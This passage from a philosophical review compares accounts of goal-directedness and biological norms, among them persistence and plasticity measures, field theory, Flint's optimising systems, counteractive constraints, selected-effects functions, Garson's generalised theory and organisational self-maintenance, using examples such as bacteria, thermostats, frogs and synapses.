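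Lee and McShea also asked a person to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along a grid, in 40 trials with the source in different places. Persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances of up to about twelve grid units, and was higher within the four units or so where the person could feel the heat. Plasticity was only 0.176. They conclude that goal-directedness has at least two partly separate components. Because the two tasks were so different, they don't conclude that bacteria are more plastic than people.

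These measurements are useful, but we can't get a norm from them. Lee and McShea say that researchers cannot use the scores to identify a goal-directed system and have to know beforehand where the goal is. They drew the finishing lines for the bacteria arbitrarily, and they calculated plasticity only from bacteria that reached the line during the recording. That restriction makes sense for comparing path lengths, but it leaves out the cases we would call failures.

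A marble in a bowl of syrup scores higher on both measures than any bacterium. If we release it on the side of the bowl, every move takes it closer to the bottom, so P = 1, and its path is as short as possible, so Q = 1. The scores measure how directly something reaches a place, and a simple physical process can be very direct.

Another difficulty is that *E. coli* cannot metabolise the attractive chemical, so the bacteria were moving towards something that could not feed them. They were doing well if measured by persistence, but making a mistake if they were supposed to be finding food.

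### Guidance by an external field

In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Gunnar Babcock and McShea (2023) argue that goal-directed systems are persistent and plastic because they always sit inside a larger physical structure, a field, that guides them. Sea turtles find the beach where they hatched by following the Earth's magnetic field, which directs a turtle back wherever it starts and however far a current carries it. The field can also be inside the organism, as long as it is outside the thing it guides. In an embryo, for example, chemical gradients guide the cells within them.

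Babcock and McShea count some unlikely things as fields, including the Milky Way, which they treat as the field of dung beetles. The beetles roll their balls of dung away from the pile in a straight line, which makes other beetles less likely to steal them. Beetles that researchers fitted with shields hiding the night sky became disoriented, while those that could see the Milky Way kept straight. Babcock and McShea also treat the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic as a field, because they are so numerous that caribou herds move towards areas with fewer of them, much as a cell moves along a chemical gradient.

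Field theory deals well with the old worry that a goal must act from the future, because the magnetic field that guides a turtle to the beach is there before the turtle arrives. The theory also gives biologists a reason to look outside an organism for what guides it. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) points out that the mechanisms inside a sunflower have no information of their own about where the sun is.

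It is less clear that the field determines the goal. The Milky Way gives the beetle a direction to steer by but contains no information about the dung pile, and an animal could use the same stars to walk towards the pile. Babcock and McShea acknowledge that the Milky Way doesn't direct most of the things inside it. So something about the beetle must make "away from the pile" its goal.

The theory does exclude things that lack persistence. McShea and Babcock's example is a thrown ball, which does not return to its path after a gust of wind, and the planet is a similar case. But they accept that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, and even that the sloping bank of a lake directs rain into the lake, which presumably means that a raindrop stuck in a hollow has failed to reach its goal. They say that the ball in the bowl is only minimally goal-directed because it is so simple. But it fully meets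 the criteria of persistence and plasticity, so they need a separate measure of simplicity and a reason to think that simple things are less goal-directed.

### Small targets and large basins

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances. Flint applies this definition to the whole physical system, without dividing it into an agent and the thing it acts on.

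One example is a computer program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If we overwrite the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. A building site with workers and a blueprint is another example, because the workers rebuild a wall if someone knocks it down. A tree also qualifies, since it grows back after losing a branch. A satellite doesn't qualify, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. Neither does a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle. The water only stays where it was, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

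Flint's definition deals with much of the objection that we can call any end state a target. *Defining optimization* compares this objection with the argument that some utility function fits any series of choices. It does not consider the problem serious, but says that a good definition has to deal with it. If a pebble lies on square 37 of a tray divided into 100 squares, and we call that square the target, we can move the pebble to square 52 and it will stay there instead of returning. If we call all 100 squares targets, the target set is no smaller than the basin. A marble in a bowl divided into 100 squares, by contrast, would end up on the same square wherever we put it.

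But Flint's definition still admits targets that nobody would call goals. By that definition, moving billiard balls optimise for stillness. If we describe the balls by their speeds as well as their positions, the states in which every ball is still are a tiny fraction of the possible states, and the balls end up in one of them however much we interfere. Flint says the balls are not an optimising system because shifting one changes the arrangement in which they come to rest, but that only rules out a particular arrangement as the target. We can rule out stillness too by leaving speeds out of the description, but then whether the system has a target depends on how we describe it.

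Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is an optimising system, though a weak one. Adding a robot that makes sure the ball reaches the bottom lets the system cope with more kinds of disturbance, such as a barrier across the slope. The robot also differs from the valley in that a tiny change to its memory could make it push the ball to the top instead. Flint calls this retargetability, and it separates the thermostat from the marble better than persistence does. We can change the thermostat's target by turning a dial, but we would have to reshape the bowl to change the marble's. However, a tree is hard to retarget, and we have at least as much reason to say that a tree has a goal as that a thermostat does.

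A review published with the essay objects that an optimising system is just a system with an attractor. The reviewer thinks the definition leaves out learning, because an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. By contrast, *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) describes Francis Heylighen's proposal that a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances don't push it out of its attractor's basin. The paper applies this to moving patterns in Lenia, a computer simulation, and suggests that such a pattern's goal may be to remain recognisable. It leaves open whether the geometry of the basin is enough to measure goal-directedness in general.

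The heated rooms give a reason to doubt it. When it is minus 15 outside and the room is below 20 °C, the thermostat runs the heater at full power, so

change in T per hour = 3 − 0.1(T + 15) = −0.1(T − 15)

With the heater fixed at half power and an outside temperature of zero,

change in T per hour = 1.5 − 0.1T = −0.1(T − 15)

Below 20 °C, the two rooms warm and cool in the same way and settle at the same temperature, but only one is five degrees short of a goal. To tell which, we have to know what would happen in other conditions or look at the mechanism.

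### Norms as states that a system restores

Unlike these writers, Bauer (2015) sets out to explain what it is for a system to be in the wrong state, in *Normative Characterization in Biological and Cognitive Explanations* (*Theoria*). When a person judges that something is wrong, the judgement normally gives them a reason to correct it. Bauer looks for something in nature that has a similar effect without anyone judging that anything is wrong, and finds it in arrangements that push a system back when it deviates.

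Bauer distinguishes preventative constraints from counteractive ones. A fence is preventative because it keeps sheep in a field but has no effect on a sheep that has already got out. A sheepdog that fetches the sheep back is counteractive. Bauer thinks only counteractive constraints create norms, because only they make it matter causally that something is out of place.

A system with such a constraint can be unstable at every moment and still centre on one state. Suppose a system in state α is equally likely to stay there, move to β or move to γ, and suppose that from β or γ it always goes straight back. It leaves α two times out of three, but in the long run it spends

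α: 60 per cent, β: 20 per cent, γ: 20 per cent

of its time in the three states. For Bauer, α is the norm, β and γ are incorrect, and where states differ by a distance, such as degrees of body temperature, being further from the norm is more incorrect. His definition therefore passes the test of degree, and it doesn't need utility or free energy.

Sweating, for example, lowers a high body temperature after it occurs rather than preventing it. Bauer says that a high temperature is incorrect because the body is disposed to correct it, not because it is dangerous. The danger explains why people have the mechanism. Similarly, a flatworm out in the open is in an incorrect state because its light-sensing cells will make it move until it is under cover, even though cover is useful because it hides the flatworm from predators.

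The obvious objection is that returning to a state doesn't make the state good. The rats that craved the electrified rod kept going back to it. If the thermostat in the heated room were wired backwards and it was 5 °C outside, the room would settle at either 35 or 5 °C and return there after small disturbances. By Bauer's definition, those temperatures would be its norms. He can reply that "incorrect" doesn't mean harmful, and that we shouldn't expect what a system corrects to be the same as what benefits it. This is consistent, but it means we can't use his norms to judge how well the rats or the room are doing.

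A more damaging problem is that the norm disappears when the mechanism breaks. If a flatworm's light-sensing cells stop working, nothing will bring it back under cover, so by Bauer's definition being in the open is no longer incorrect for that worm. Bauer acknowledges that this is counterintuitive, but answers that the intuition treats survival as a universal norm for living things, and that nothing in nature works like a judge enforcing it. In his view, organisms just do things that make their survival more or less likely. Whether survival can be a norm without such a judge is the question for accounts based on self-maintenance. But whatever the answer, biologists want to say that the worm's sensors have failed. Bauer's definition can treat a deviation as an error, but not a fault in the mechanism that corrects deviations.

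Bauer has a partial remedy, because he also finds counteractive constraints in populations. Pronghorn fawns hide by lying still, and eagles catch those that fidget, which keeps stillness common. A jittery fawn therefore counts as hiding poorly even if nothing in the fawn corrects its fidgeting. We could say the same of the blind flatworm if predators remove worms that stay in the open. But Bauer says that such a norm applies first to the population and only indirectly to individuals. For example, if a population tends to return to equal numbers of males and females, a male in a population with too many males contributes to what is wrong with the population, but being male isn't itself wrong. By this reasoning, the blind flatworm would at most contribute to its population having too many exposed worms, which isn't what we meant by saying that its sensors had failed.

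Bauer also accepts that some lifeless systems have norms. He thinks it would be odd if they didn't, since there is no sharp boundary between living and lifeless things, and suggests that physicists rarely mention norms because stable systems are not their main subject. But a bowl acts on a marble as a counteractive constraint, so the definition implies that a marble on the side of a bowl ought not to be there, which is as hard to accept as the conclusion about the raindrop.

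### Are the goals really there?

In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) asks whether statements about the goals of biological processes describe objective facts. Nagel and others assumed they knew which processes were goal-directed and tested their definitions against that list. Okasha doubts that the processes on it have much in common. Explaining how a tadpole becomes a frog does not help explain how a salmon finds its way back to the stream where it was born. Psychologists have also found that people tend to see purpose where there is none, from an early age. Perhaps we group these processes together only because they remind us of someone pursuing a goal, in which case we project goals onto nature.

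These doubts aren't decisive. Spiders and hawks catch their prey in different ways, but both are predators. If people tend to see purposes everywhere, we should distrust our first impressions of the marble and the bacterium, but that doesn't show that neither has a goal. Okasha's stronger argument is that definitions based on behaviour have failed to exclude the marble, to identify a single goal for each process, and to explain how a process can have a goal that it never reaches.

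The daily movement of tiny freshwater plankton up and down in the water shows how hard it can be to identify a goal. Okasha reports the philosopher Larry Wright's claim that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them constant, while its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Wright says we can discover the goal by experimenting with lamps. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but agrees that light is the main cue. Abel and colleagues note that behaviour leaves a system's goal undetermined unless someone intervenes. Using lamps is an intervention that helps, because it shows that the plankton follow light and not something that usually goes with it.

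The way a system corrects disturbances doesn't show what counts as success for it. Suppose a lamp leads plankton into the path of a fish. They have succeeded if their goal is a constant level of light, but made a mistake if it is safety. Similarly, if we put a candle next to a thermostat's sensor, the heater stays off and the room gets cold, but the sensor stays at 20 °C. The thermostat reliably restores the temperature of its sensor, so if we define its goal by what it restores, it has made no mistake. The more carefully we establish which signal a system responds to, the fewer of its mistakes we can recognise using this kind of definition. Platelets that started a clot where there was no wound would also have made no mistake by this definition, as long as they were responding to their usual signal.

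Goals that a system never reaches are less of a problem if we can consider what it would have done under other conditions. A salmon whose stream has dried up would have reached it in a wetter year, just as the thermostat would have reached 20 °C in milder weather. But Lee and McShea recall a 1959 objection by the philosopher Israel Scheffler. People have searched for the philosopher's stone, which doesn't exist and so can't send them feedback. They were certainly looking for it, even though they wouldn't have found it under any realistic conditions.

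Okasha concludes that we should define goals by what is inside the system rather than by its behaviour. Nagel had resisted this because we can usually tell that something is goal-directed without seeing its internal workings. Okasha replies that how we recognise goal-directedness is a separate question from what makes something goal-directed. The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that goal-directed processes follow an evolved program in the genes, but Okasha considers the genetic program at best a metaphor, because genes respond so much to their surroundings. He prefers the idea that the system contains a representation of the goal, not necessarily a conscious one, that helps to cause its behaviour. If the processes we call goal-directed share no such feature, he thinks we should accept that they are not a natural kind.

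There is evidence that some animals have such representations. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed testing whether a rat still presses a lever after researchers have made it dislike the reward. If it does, the lever-pressing is only a habit. Okasha thinks there is every reason to believe that some animals act on representations, as people do. However, experiments indicate that *Portia* spiders, which seem to plan the long detours they take to reach their prey, steer by a simple rule about horizontal lines in view.

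Requiring a system to represent its goal would solve several of the earlier problems. The thermostat's setting stays at 20 °C even on the coldest day, so we can say what temperature it is failing to reach. The fixed heater and the marble have no such setting. But *E. coli* may not have one either, since it can drift towards sugar just by comparing the present concentration with a recent one, without a stored target. If goals require representations, the bacterium may have no goal.

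Representations also raise the question of norms again. Suppose the dial on a thermostat has slipped, so that when it points to 20 the room stays at 18. Either the thermostat represents 20 °C and keeps getting it wrong, or it represents 18 °C and has a misleading label. Its behaviour fits both descriptions. We would say that it is getting it wrong, because the manufacturer meant the dial to show the temperature of the room. The rat has no designer, so if one of its representations can be wrong, something else has to determine what that representation is supposed to be about.

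## Norms defined by a history of selection

Natural selection might supply norms for organisms, as designers do for artefacts. Rats have hearts partly because the hearts of earlier rats pumped blood, even though nobody made them for that purpose. By the selected-effects definition, a trait should do whatever earlier versions of it did that explains why it exists now. This definition seems right to give norms to the bacterium but not to the planet, because earlier bacteria swam towards food and multiplied as a result, whereas planets don't have offspring.

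### What earlier hearts did

In the 1970s Larry Wright proposed that Z is the function of X if X is there because it does Z, and Z happens because X is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, objected that this kind of explanation works only for artefacts. A sundial has a pointer because somebody expected it to cast a shadow. Nobody put hearts into vertebrates, so Cummins thought what hearts do is "causally irrelevant" to their presence.

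He is right about any individual heart, which has to exist before it can pump. But the pumping of earlier hearts kept animals alive to pass on the genes for making hearts, so it can help explain why there are hearts today. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) relies on past causes of this kind. She denies that her definition overlaps with Wright's, on the grounds that his "because" doesn't refer to history. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) defines a trait's proper function more briefly, as the effect for which natural selection selected it.

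Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, sets out Millikan's definition in full. Suppose copying has given a thing some character C, such as the structure of a heart. Doing F is then its function if three conditions hold:

1. Some of its ancestors did F.
2. Having C caused them to do F, so that things with C did F more often than things without it.
3. That difference helps to explain why the thing exists now.

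One thing copies a feature of another if changing that feature in the original would have changed the copy in the same way. Genes meet this condition. Arms don't, because you would still have been born with two if both your parents had lost their left arms in childhood. Hearts aren't copies of earlier hearts either, but they count as reproduced indirectly because copied genes produce them.

For something to have a function, it must have a history of selection as well as copying. Roloff reports that Millikan noticed that the Earth's position and velocity last year led to the same position and velocity this year, and that a different position and velocity last year would have led to different results this year. By her test, then, the Earth's orbit copies itself. But it has no function, because it doesn't exist as a result of doing something that its rivals did less often.

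The heart's thumping doesn't count as its function, for a related reason. Hearts that pumped also thumped, so selection spread both effects. But animals survived because their hearts moved blood, and they would have survived with silent hearts, so there was selection *for* pumping and only selection *of* thumping.

The definition allows for malfunction because a heart's history determines what it should do, whether or not it can do it now. A heart that has never pumped properly still comes from hearts that spread because they pumped. So the weak hearts in the herd of deer with the parasite are all malfunctioning, however common they are. Millikan points out that even the typical mating display may fail to attract a mate, although that is what it is for.

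Most selected-effects theorists count only fairly recent selection. Otherwise a penguin's inability to fly would count as a malfunction, since its distant ancestors flew. More recent selection has favoured penguins' wings for swimming.

### Functions without a history

Cummins defines a part's function as whatever we mention it doing when we explain how a system can do something complicated by what its parts can do. This definition doesn't depend on why the part is there. A worker on an assembly line may be able to sing, but her function is to fit the wheels, because that helps explain how the line produces cars. The heart's function is to pump because its pumping helps explain how the circulatory system carries food and oxygen.

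These causal-role functions don't depend on utility or free energy, and much of what physiologists do is identify them. But Cummins says that anything whose function is to pump must be capable of pumping. On his account, a diseased heart that can't pump at all doesn't have that function, so it can't be failing to perform it.

Millikan objects to explaining why a diseased heart should pump by its resemblance to hearts that do. She asks how much resemblance is enough, and why it should create an obligation. Driftwood may look very like an oar without being a bad oar. A can opener built on a completely new principle is still a can opener even if it doesn't work and resembles no earlier one.

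Causal-role functions also depend on what we want to explain. The heart's beat helps explain why the circulatory system makes a throbbing noise, so we could call throbbing the heart's function. Cummins replies that this explanation is hardly worth giving, because the parts make noises much like the noise of the whole. He admits that this case differs from pumping only in degree. Millikan's example of clouds is harder to dismiss as uninteresting. Clouds produce rain in the water cycle, which helps explain how soil stays moist, but a cloud that drifts away without raining hasn't failed.

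Cummins wasn't trying to define purposes, so this doesn't refute him. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, uses Cummins's account to strengthen the historical one. On this view, a trait's proper functions are the causal roles that explain how ancestors with the trait survived and reproduced. We then use Cummins's method to find out what hearts do, and history to decide which of those things they should do.

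### Whether fitness brings maximisation back

Selection involves differences in fitness, which is roughly the number of offspring an organism can expect to have. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that because selection eliminated unsuccessful organisms, we may assume that the rest have values "aimed at maximizing their fitness". If the selected-effects definition relied on this assumption, it would fail the test of independence, because fitness would then be a utility function.

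But selection needs only a difference between the variants that actually existed. Suppose animals with one kind of heart leave 2.2 offspring on average and those with another leave 2.0. Each generation multiplies the ratio of the first kind to the second by 1.1. If the ratio starts at 1 to 100, then after 100 generations it is

(1/100) × 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 138

so more than 99 per cent of the animals have the first kind of heart. If its advantage was that it pumped better, pumping is its function. Perhaps a third kind of heart would have allowed 2.5 offspring, but the necessary mutation never occurred. The hearts that did spread aren't malfunctioning because they fall short of it.

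The norm that a heart should pump can also apply where pumping makes no difference to fitness. Mules almost never have offspring, however well their blood circulates. But a mule inherits its heart from horses and donkeys, in which hearts spread because they pumped blood, so the mule's heart should pump too, and it has failed if it can't.

Selection can even favour an effect that harms the organism. The philosopher David Buller discusses the segregation distorter gene in fruit flies. When a male has one copy of this gene, it disrupts the development of sperm that carry the other version. Imagine that such a male would normally produce 1,000 working sperm, half of them with the gene, and that the gene disables 450 of the rest. He then has 550 working sperm, of which 500 carry the gene:

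500 / 550 ≈ 91 per cent

The gene sabotages some of a male fly's sperm, leaving him with fewer working sperm, yet it reaches more than its usual half share of his offspring. Buller considers the case an embarrassment for the selected-effects definition, which seems to make this sabotage the gene's function. That is an odd function, but the case shows that the norm comes from whatever selection favoured, which need not be what is best for the fly.

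Millikan defines the normal conditions for a trait as those in which it in fact helped the animal's ancestors. She rejects defining them as the conditions in which the trait would do most for survival and reproduction. A mouse would do best in a world without cats and with a drug against ageing in its water, but those are not the conditions in which the traits of earlier mice helped them. This account doesn't require utility or variational free energy, or the assumption that a mouse is trying to maximise anything.

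### Swampman and other beginners

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck a swamp and accidentally assembled an exact duplicate of him, which philosophers call Swampman. Swampman's heart would pump as Davidson's did, but by the selected-effects definition it would have no function, because it would have no ancestors. Millikan accepts this conclusion for a similar case. She says that such a creature "falls under no norms", so none of its parts could be defective.

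She compares the duplicate's heart with fool's gold, which looks like gold but has a different composition. She means her definition to identify what purposes really are, as chemists did for water when they discovered that it is H₂O, and not to match everything people would say about imaginary cases. Nothing as complicated and well suited to survival as a human body has ever appeared without a history of selection. Our habit of seeing purposes in such things is therefore reliable, just as litmus paper is a good test for acids even though turning litmus red isn't what makes something an acid.

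This is a reasonable defence of a theory about hearts, but it is a less satisfying answer to our question. A duplicate bacterium that swam away from the only food nearby and starved would seem to have failed just as an ordinary bacterium does. The first things that reproduced are a real example of the problem. They had no history of selection, so by this definition nothing that happened to them could count as going wrong. A defender can accept that norms came into existence gradually as selection proceeded.

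New traits raise a similar problem. Barandiaran objects that a trait can benefit an organism before selection has had time to act on it. A defender can reply that the trait is useful but doesn't yet have a function. The distinction affects what counts as failure. If a new mutation gave an animal a slightly different heart valve, and the new feature did nothing, we would have no reason to say that the feature had failed. The blog post *Selection is Inescapable* adds that a rival account, on which functions depend on regular performance, has the same difficulty, because the first heart to beat more slowly than its predecessors hasn't yet done so regularly.

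Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, describes Krohs's version of the objection, that Millikan can give functions only to traits that selection has favoured. But Millikan also allows derived functions. If selection has given a device the function of producing things that do a certain job, a new product of that device can inherit the job. For example, a flounder changes its skin to match the seabed. If it settles on a seabed with a pattern no flounder has ever met, its skin should still match, because the mechanism that colours the skin has the function of matching it to the seabed. Derived functions cover new products of old mechanisms but not new mutations.

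A weaker objection, from Barandiaran, is that we couldn't judge an organism whose history we didn't know. If we found a single microbe on Mars, we might have no idea what its parts were for, but our ignorance wouldn't show that it had no norms.

### Whether history matters now

Barandiaran reports another criticism, that evolutionary history does nothing within an organism today. Blood moves because of pressures and valves, and two hearts with the same structure will pump it equally well even if their evolutionary histories differ. So it is hard to see how a function that depends on ancestry could help explain how the heart works.

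Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, accepts that functions defined by past selection lack the relevant causal power, but argues that physiologists can still use them to explain how complex systems operate. There is some reason to agree, because a textbook describes a working heart, though many hearts have something wrong with them, and its writers need a way to decide which hearts to describe. The history of selection can provide one, even though it is not part of what makes a heart pump now. Similarly, a rock is igneous because it formed from molten material, though its weight and hardness depend only on its present state.

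The criticism is stronger against anyone who wants to use a norm to explain what an organism does next. We can predict a bacterium's movements from its chemistry without knowing where the chemistry came from. The history of selection helps us say which movements are mistakes and explain why bacteria have that chemistry.

### Which hearts count as hearts

The charge that this definition is circular, which Barandiaran also mentions, fails because we can say why selection favoured a trait without first knowing its function. To say that earlier hearts spread because they pumped blood, we need only know that they pumped and that this kept animals alive. These are ordinary causal facts, and we can establish them without assuming that the hearts were supposed to pump.

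Bence Nanay raises a more difficult version of the circularity objection. To find out what a deformed heart should do, we look at what earlier hearts did, so we need to know which earlier organs were of the same type. If we group them together because they all had the function of pumping, we have used functions to define functions. *Note on the Individuation of Biological Traits* (Capraru 2018) summarises the replies. Paul Griffiths proposed identifying the trait's history without using functional categories. Karen Neander and Alex Rosenberg proposed that selection acts on lineages, so your heart belongs with your mother's and grandmother's because it descends from them. Nanay answered that we can't pick out those lineages without already having a way to sort traits into types.

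Biologists also group traits by homology, or shared ancestry. A bat's wing and a human arm are homologous although they do different jobs. But Rosenberg and Neander (2009) argue in *Are Homologies (Selected Effect or Causal Role) Function Free?* that many judgements of homology depend on earlier judgements about selected functions. If they are right, appealing to homology can't always avoid the circularity.

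Millikan's account of copying suggests a way to define an organ's function without circularity. We can trace a stretch of DNA back through its copies without knowing what it is for, then ask what it did that explains its spread. If it spread by helping to build an organ that pumped blood, we can group the organs by the genes that built them. We would then be defining the functions of organs by those of genes. Doing this for a real heart would take a great deal of work, since many genes help to build it and most of them also do other things.

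### The frog and the pellet

A frog snaps at small, dark things that move past it. Usually these are flies, but it will also snap at a lead pellet if somebody flicks one by. We would like to say that the frog has made a mistake. Jerry Fodor objected that selection doesn't settle the matter, because where frogs evolved, nearly all the small, dark, moving things were flies. The frogs that left more offspring were good at snapping at flies, and they were equally good at snapping at small, dark, moving things. The verdict depends on which description we choose:

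| What the frog should snap at | Snapping at a pellet | Snapping at a small edible moth |
|---|---|---|
| Small, dark, moving things | Correct | Correct |
| Flies | Mistake | Mistake |
| Food | Mistake | Correct |

We can use causes to narrow this down, as we did with the heart's noise. Catching flies helped frogs because flies are nourishing. Frogs would have done just as well on moths and would have starved on pellets, which favours food. But darkness and movement were causes too, since they set off the snap, and a frog that couldn't respond to them would have caught nothing.

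Millikan and Neander disagree about such cases. Millikan emphasises what the frog needed for its snapping to be useful, while Neander emphasises what its visual system responded to. They could both be right about different parts of the frog. The cells in its eye should respond to small, dark, moving things, and they do so when a pellet goes past. Its feeding system as a whole should get food into its stomach, and it fails when the frog snaps at the pellet. Similarly, when platelets start a clot where there is no wound, their receptors have worked properly but the clotting system has failed.

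As with the mouse and its cheese, there may be no fact about whether frogs should catch food in general or only the kinds of insect their ancestors ate. But a pellet is neither food nor an insect, so we can still call swallowing one a failure.

### Selection within a brain

Justin Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that a trait's function is the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or retention in a population. Differential retention means that some things last longer than others because of what they do, so on this view things can acquire functions without reproducing.

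Garson's main example is the competition between synapses, the connections through which neurons pass signals. Most neurons in a certain layer of a kitten's visual cortex normally respond to both eyes. In 1963 Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel reported that if a patch covers one eye from birth, most of these neurons come to respond only to the other eye, even after the patch comes off. Disuse alone doesn't explain this, because a kitten that can't see with either eye keeps neurons that respond to both. The synapses from the working eye apparently displace the others. Garson concludes that the surviving synapses have acquired the function of carrying visual information, because they survived by doing so.

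Garson argues that anyone who accepts the traditional definition of function should accept his. The traditional definition distinguishes functions from accidents, explains why traits are there, and allows for malfunction, and his does the same for synapses. For example, a surviving synapse malfunctions if it later stops carrying signals, because carrying signals explains its survival. Garson doesn't think every change in the brain creates a function. When a connection gets stronger because two neurons are often active together, he gives it a new function only if it competed with other connections.

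Millikan could give the synapses derived functions instead, because evolution has given the brain mechanisms for adapting to its surroundings. Garson finds this needlessly roundabout. The choice matters when learning leads an animal to do something harmful. Garson suggests that the brain's reward system could have the evolved function of pursuing food and sex, and could also acquire, within one lifetime, a function of pursuing cocaine at their expense. Harriet Fagerberg counts such conflicts against his theory, but he thinks they are an interesting result and adds that the traditional theory has them too. In water striders, for example, selection between individuals may favour sexual aggression while selection between groups opposes it. If so, whether a trait has failed can depend on which process of selection we mean.

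### Rocks on a beach

Waves wear away soft rocks faster than hard ones, so after a long time only the hard ones remain. If this differential retention is enough to create a function, then a rock is supposed to resist erosion and malfunctions when it crumbles.

Garson first replied that selection requires a population, whose members affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing. Rocks scattered on a beach aren't a population in this sense, because none affects how fast the others wear away. But Neander pointed out that rocks in a pile rub together, and the harder ones grind down the softer. Garson answered that in a population each member affects many others, not just its neighbours. Critics then gave the examples of rocks tumbling down a mountain or in a stone-polishing machine, where every rock can hit every other.

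Roloff concluded in 2023 that supporters of the generalised theory still had no workable notion of a population. He also thinks that functions acquired by lasting longer explain less than those acquired by reproduction, and that we should distinguish the two. Pierrick Bourrat would accept that the rocks have functions but treat this as an uninteresting case. Garson rejects this because a definition of function should broadly fit how biologists use the word, and they don't say that anything has gone wrong when a rock crumbles.

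In 2024 he revised the definition to require that the members of a population be of the same type and affect one another's prospects through their use of common resources. Two mice running for the same food pellet meet this condition, because if one eats it, the other can't. The tumbling rocks have no common resource, so they have no functions. The traditional theory has similar problems. Clay crystals may undergo a kind of natural selection as they grow and split, but nobody thinks a crystal malfunctions if it stays in one piece.

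In *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, Dussault and Bouchard (2025) consider whether the generalised theory could give functions to the parts of ecosystems. They grant that it avoids some of the objections to using the traditional theory in ecology. Barandiaran (2025) looks for norms in how an organism's parts depend on one another now, rather than in a history of selection.

Garson's revised definition may also give functions to planets. The planets formed from a disc of gas and dust around the young Sun. Bodies that pulled in more material grew larger and left less for the others, many of which they absorbed or ejected. The survivors therefore lasted because of how they drew on a common supply, so the revised definition seems to give them the function of gathering dust. The traditional theory avoids this result because planets don't reproduce. Garson could reply that a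 planet doesn't *use* dust as a mouse uses food. That is plausible, because a mouse needs food to survive, while a planet can last without any more dust. But this difference concerns what each needs to continue existing, and we can see it without knowing anything about their histories.

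## Norms defined by self-maintenance

Some philosophers of biology base norms on what a system needs to do in order to go on existing. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some systems exist only because of what they themselves do.
2. Some of the things such a system might do would therefore keep it in existence, and others would end it.
3. Which are which is a fact about the system, whatever anybody thinks of it.
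4. So the system should do what keeps it in existence, and its parts should do their share.

A system's norms can be defined by what it must do to keep existing. A bacterium's proteins and membrane keep breaking down, and it uses energy from sugar to rebuild them, so it should find sugar, and it fails if it drifts into water without any. This definition doesn't mention utility or free energy. It also doesn't require a history, so it correctly applies to the first living things and to a duplicate bacterium, which fails if it swims away from the only food nearby. A planet has no such norm, because it doesn't have to do anything to remain a planet.

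The first three steps are factual claims, and only the fourth uses "should". But the first step is already a problem, because it is also true of candle flames.

### From Kant to the organisational account

In 1790 Kant described organisms as things whose parts produce and sustain one another. A tree's roots supply water to its leaves, for example, and the leaves feed the roots. According to *On the naturalisation of teleology* (García-Valdecasas, 2021), Kant saw no way to explain this with Newton's mechanics, so we have to treat purposes in nature as if they were real without being able to say why. *Living is a teleologically-constituted mode of being* (2025) says that most of Kant's followers use purpose only as a research tool, because imagining that someone designed an organism helps them discover its mechanisms. Others try to show that the purposes are real.

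The philosopher Hans Jonas connected purpose with metabolism in the 1960s. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela then described the cell as autopoietic, or self-producing, because its processes make the components and boundary they depend on. At first they called such systems "purposeless" and thought purposes belonged to the observer's description. Varela later changed his mind, partly because of Jonas, and in a paper published after his death, he and Andreas Weber attributed "intrinsic teleology" to life.

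Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard argued in 2002 that self-maintenance is enough to explain norms. Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno developed this into the organisational account of functions. On this account, a part's function is what it contributes to maintaining an organisation that in turn maintains the part. Your heart should pump because pumping helps keep your body alive, and your body keeps your heart alive.

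### Why a flame might not count

Bickhard distinguished simple from recursive self-maintenance, as Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Life as Plasmas*. A candle flame is a simple case, because it keeps itself going but can't change what it does when the wax runs low. A bacterium maintains itself recursively, because it switches between swimming straight and tumbling to suit the conditions.

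The bacterium can therefore go wrong in a way the flame can't, by switching at the wrong time. By this definition, the *E. coli* that swam towards a chemical they couldn't metabolise made a mistake, because going there didn't help keep them alive.

A thermostat also switches between two activities, but warming the room does nothing to maintain the thermostat. A robot vacuum cleaner is harder to exclude, because it keeps itself running by stopping cleaning and returning to its charger when its battery is low. However, it doesn't make its own wheels, battery or charger, and Moreno and Mossio's idea of closure of constraints explains why that might matter.

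A constraint, in their sense, affects a process without being altered by it while the process takes place. An enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged, although over a longer time it breaks down and the cell has to replace it. One constraint depends on another if the second guides the process that produces or repairs the first. A set of constraints is closed if each depends on others in the set and together they maintain the whole set.

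In a cell, ribosomes assemble enzymes, some enzymes make the fatty molecules that form the membrane, and the membrane keeps in the materials from which the cell builds new ribosomes. If the membrane bursts, those materials drift away. The ribosomes wear out without replacement, the cell can't make new enzymes, and then nothing can rebuild the membrane. The ribosomes, enzymes and membrane therefore form a closed loop of constraints, although the cell is open to matter and energy because sugar and waste pass in and out.

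The water cycle is also circular, but it doesn't have closure. The sun's heat and the slopes of the hills constrain it, and they would be there even if it never rained. The robot vacuum cleaner doesn't have closure either, because people made the constraints it depends on.

It is less clear that closure excludes flames and storms. Moreno and Mossio say that these maintain themselves through a single constraint, while an organism's constraints can do so only collectively, so the difference is partly one of number and complexity. García-Valdecasas notes that Mossio and Leonardo Bich are prepared, somewhat reluctantly, to accept that some such structures may determine themselves as organisms do.

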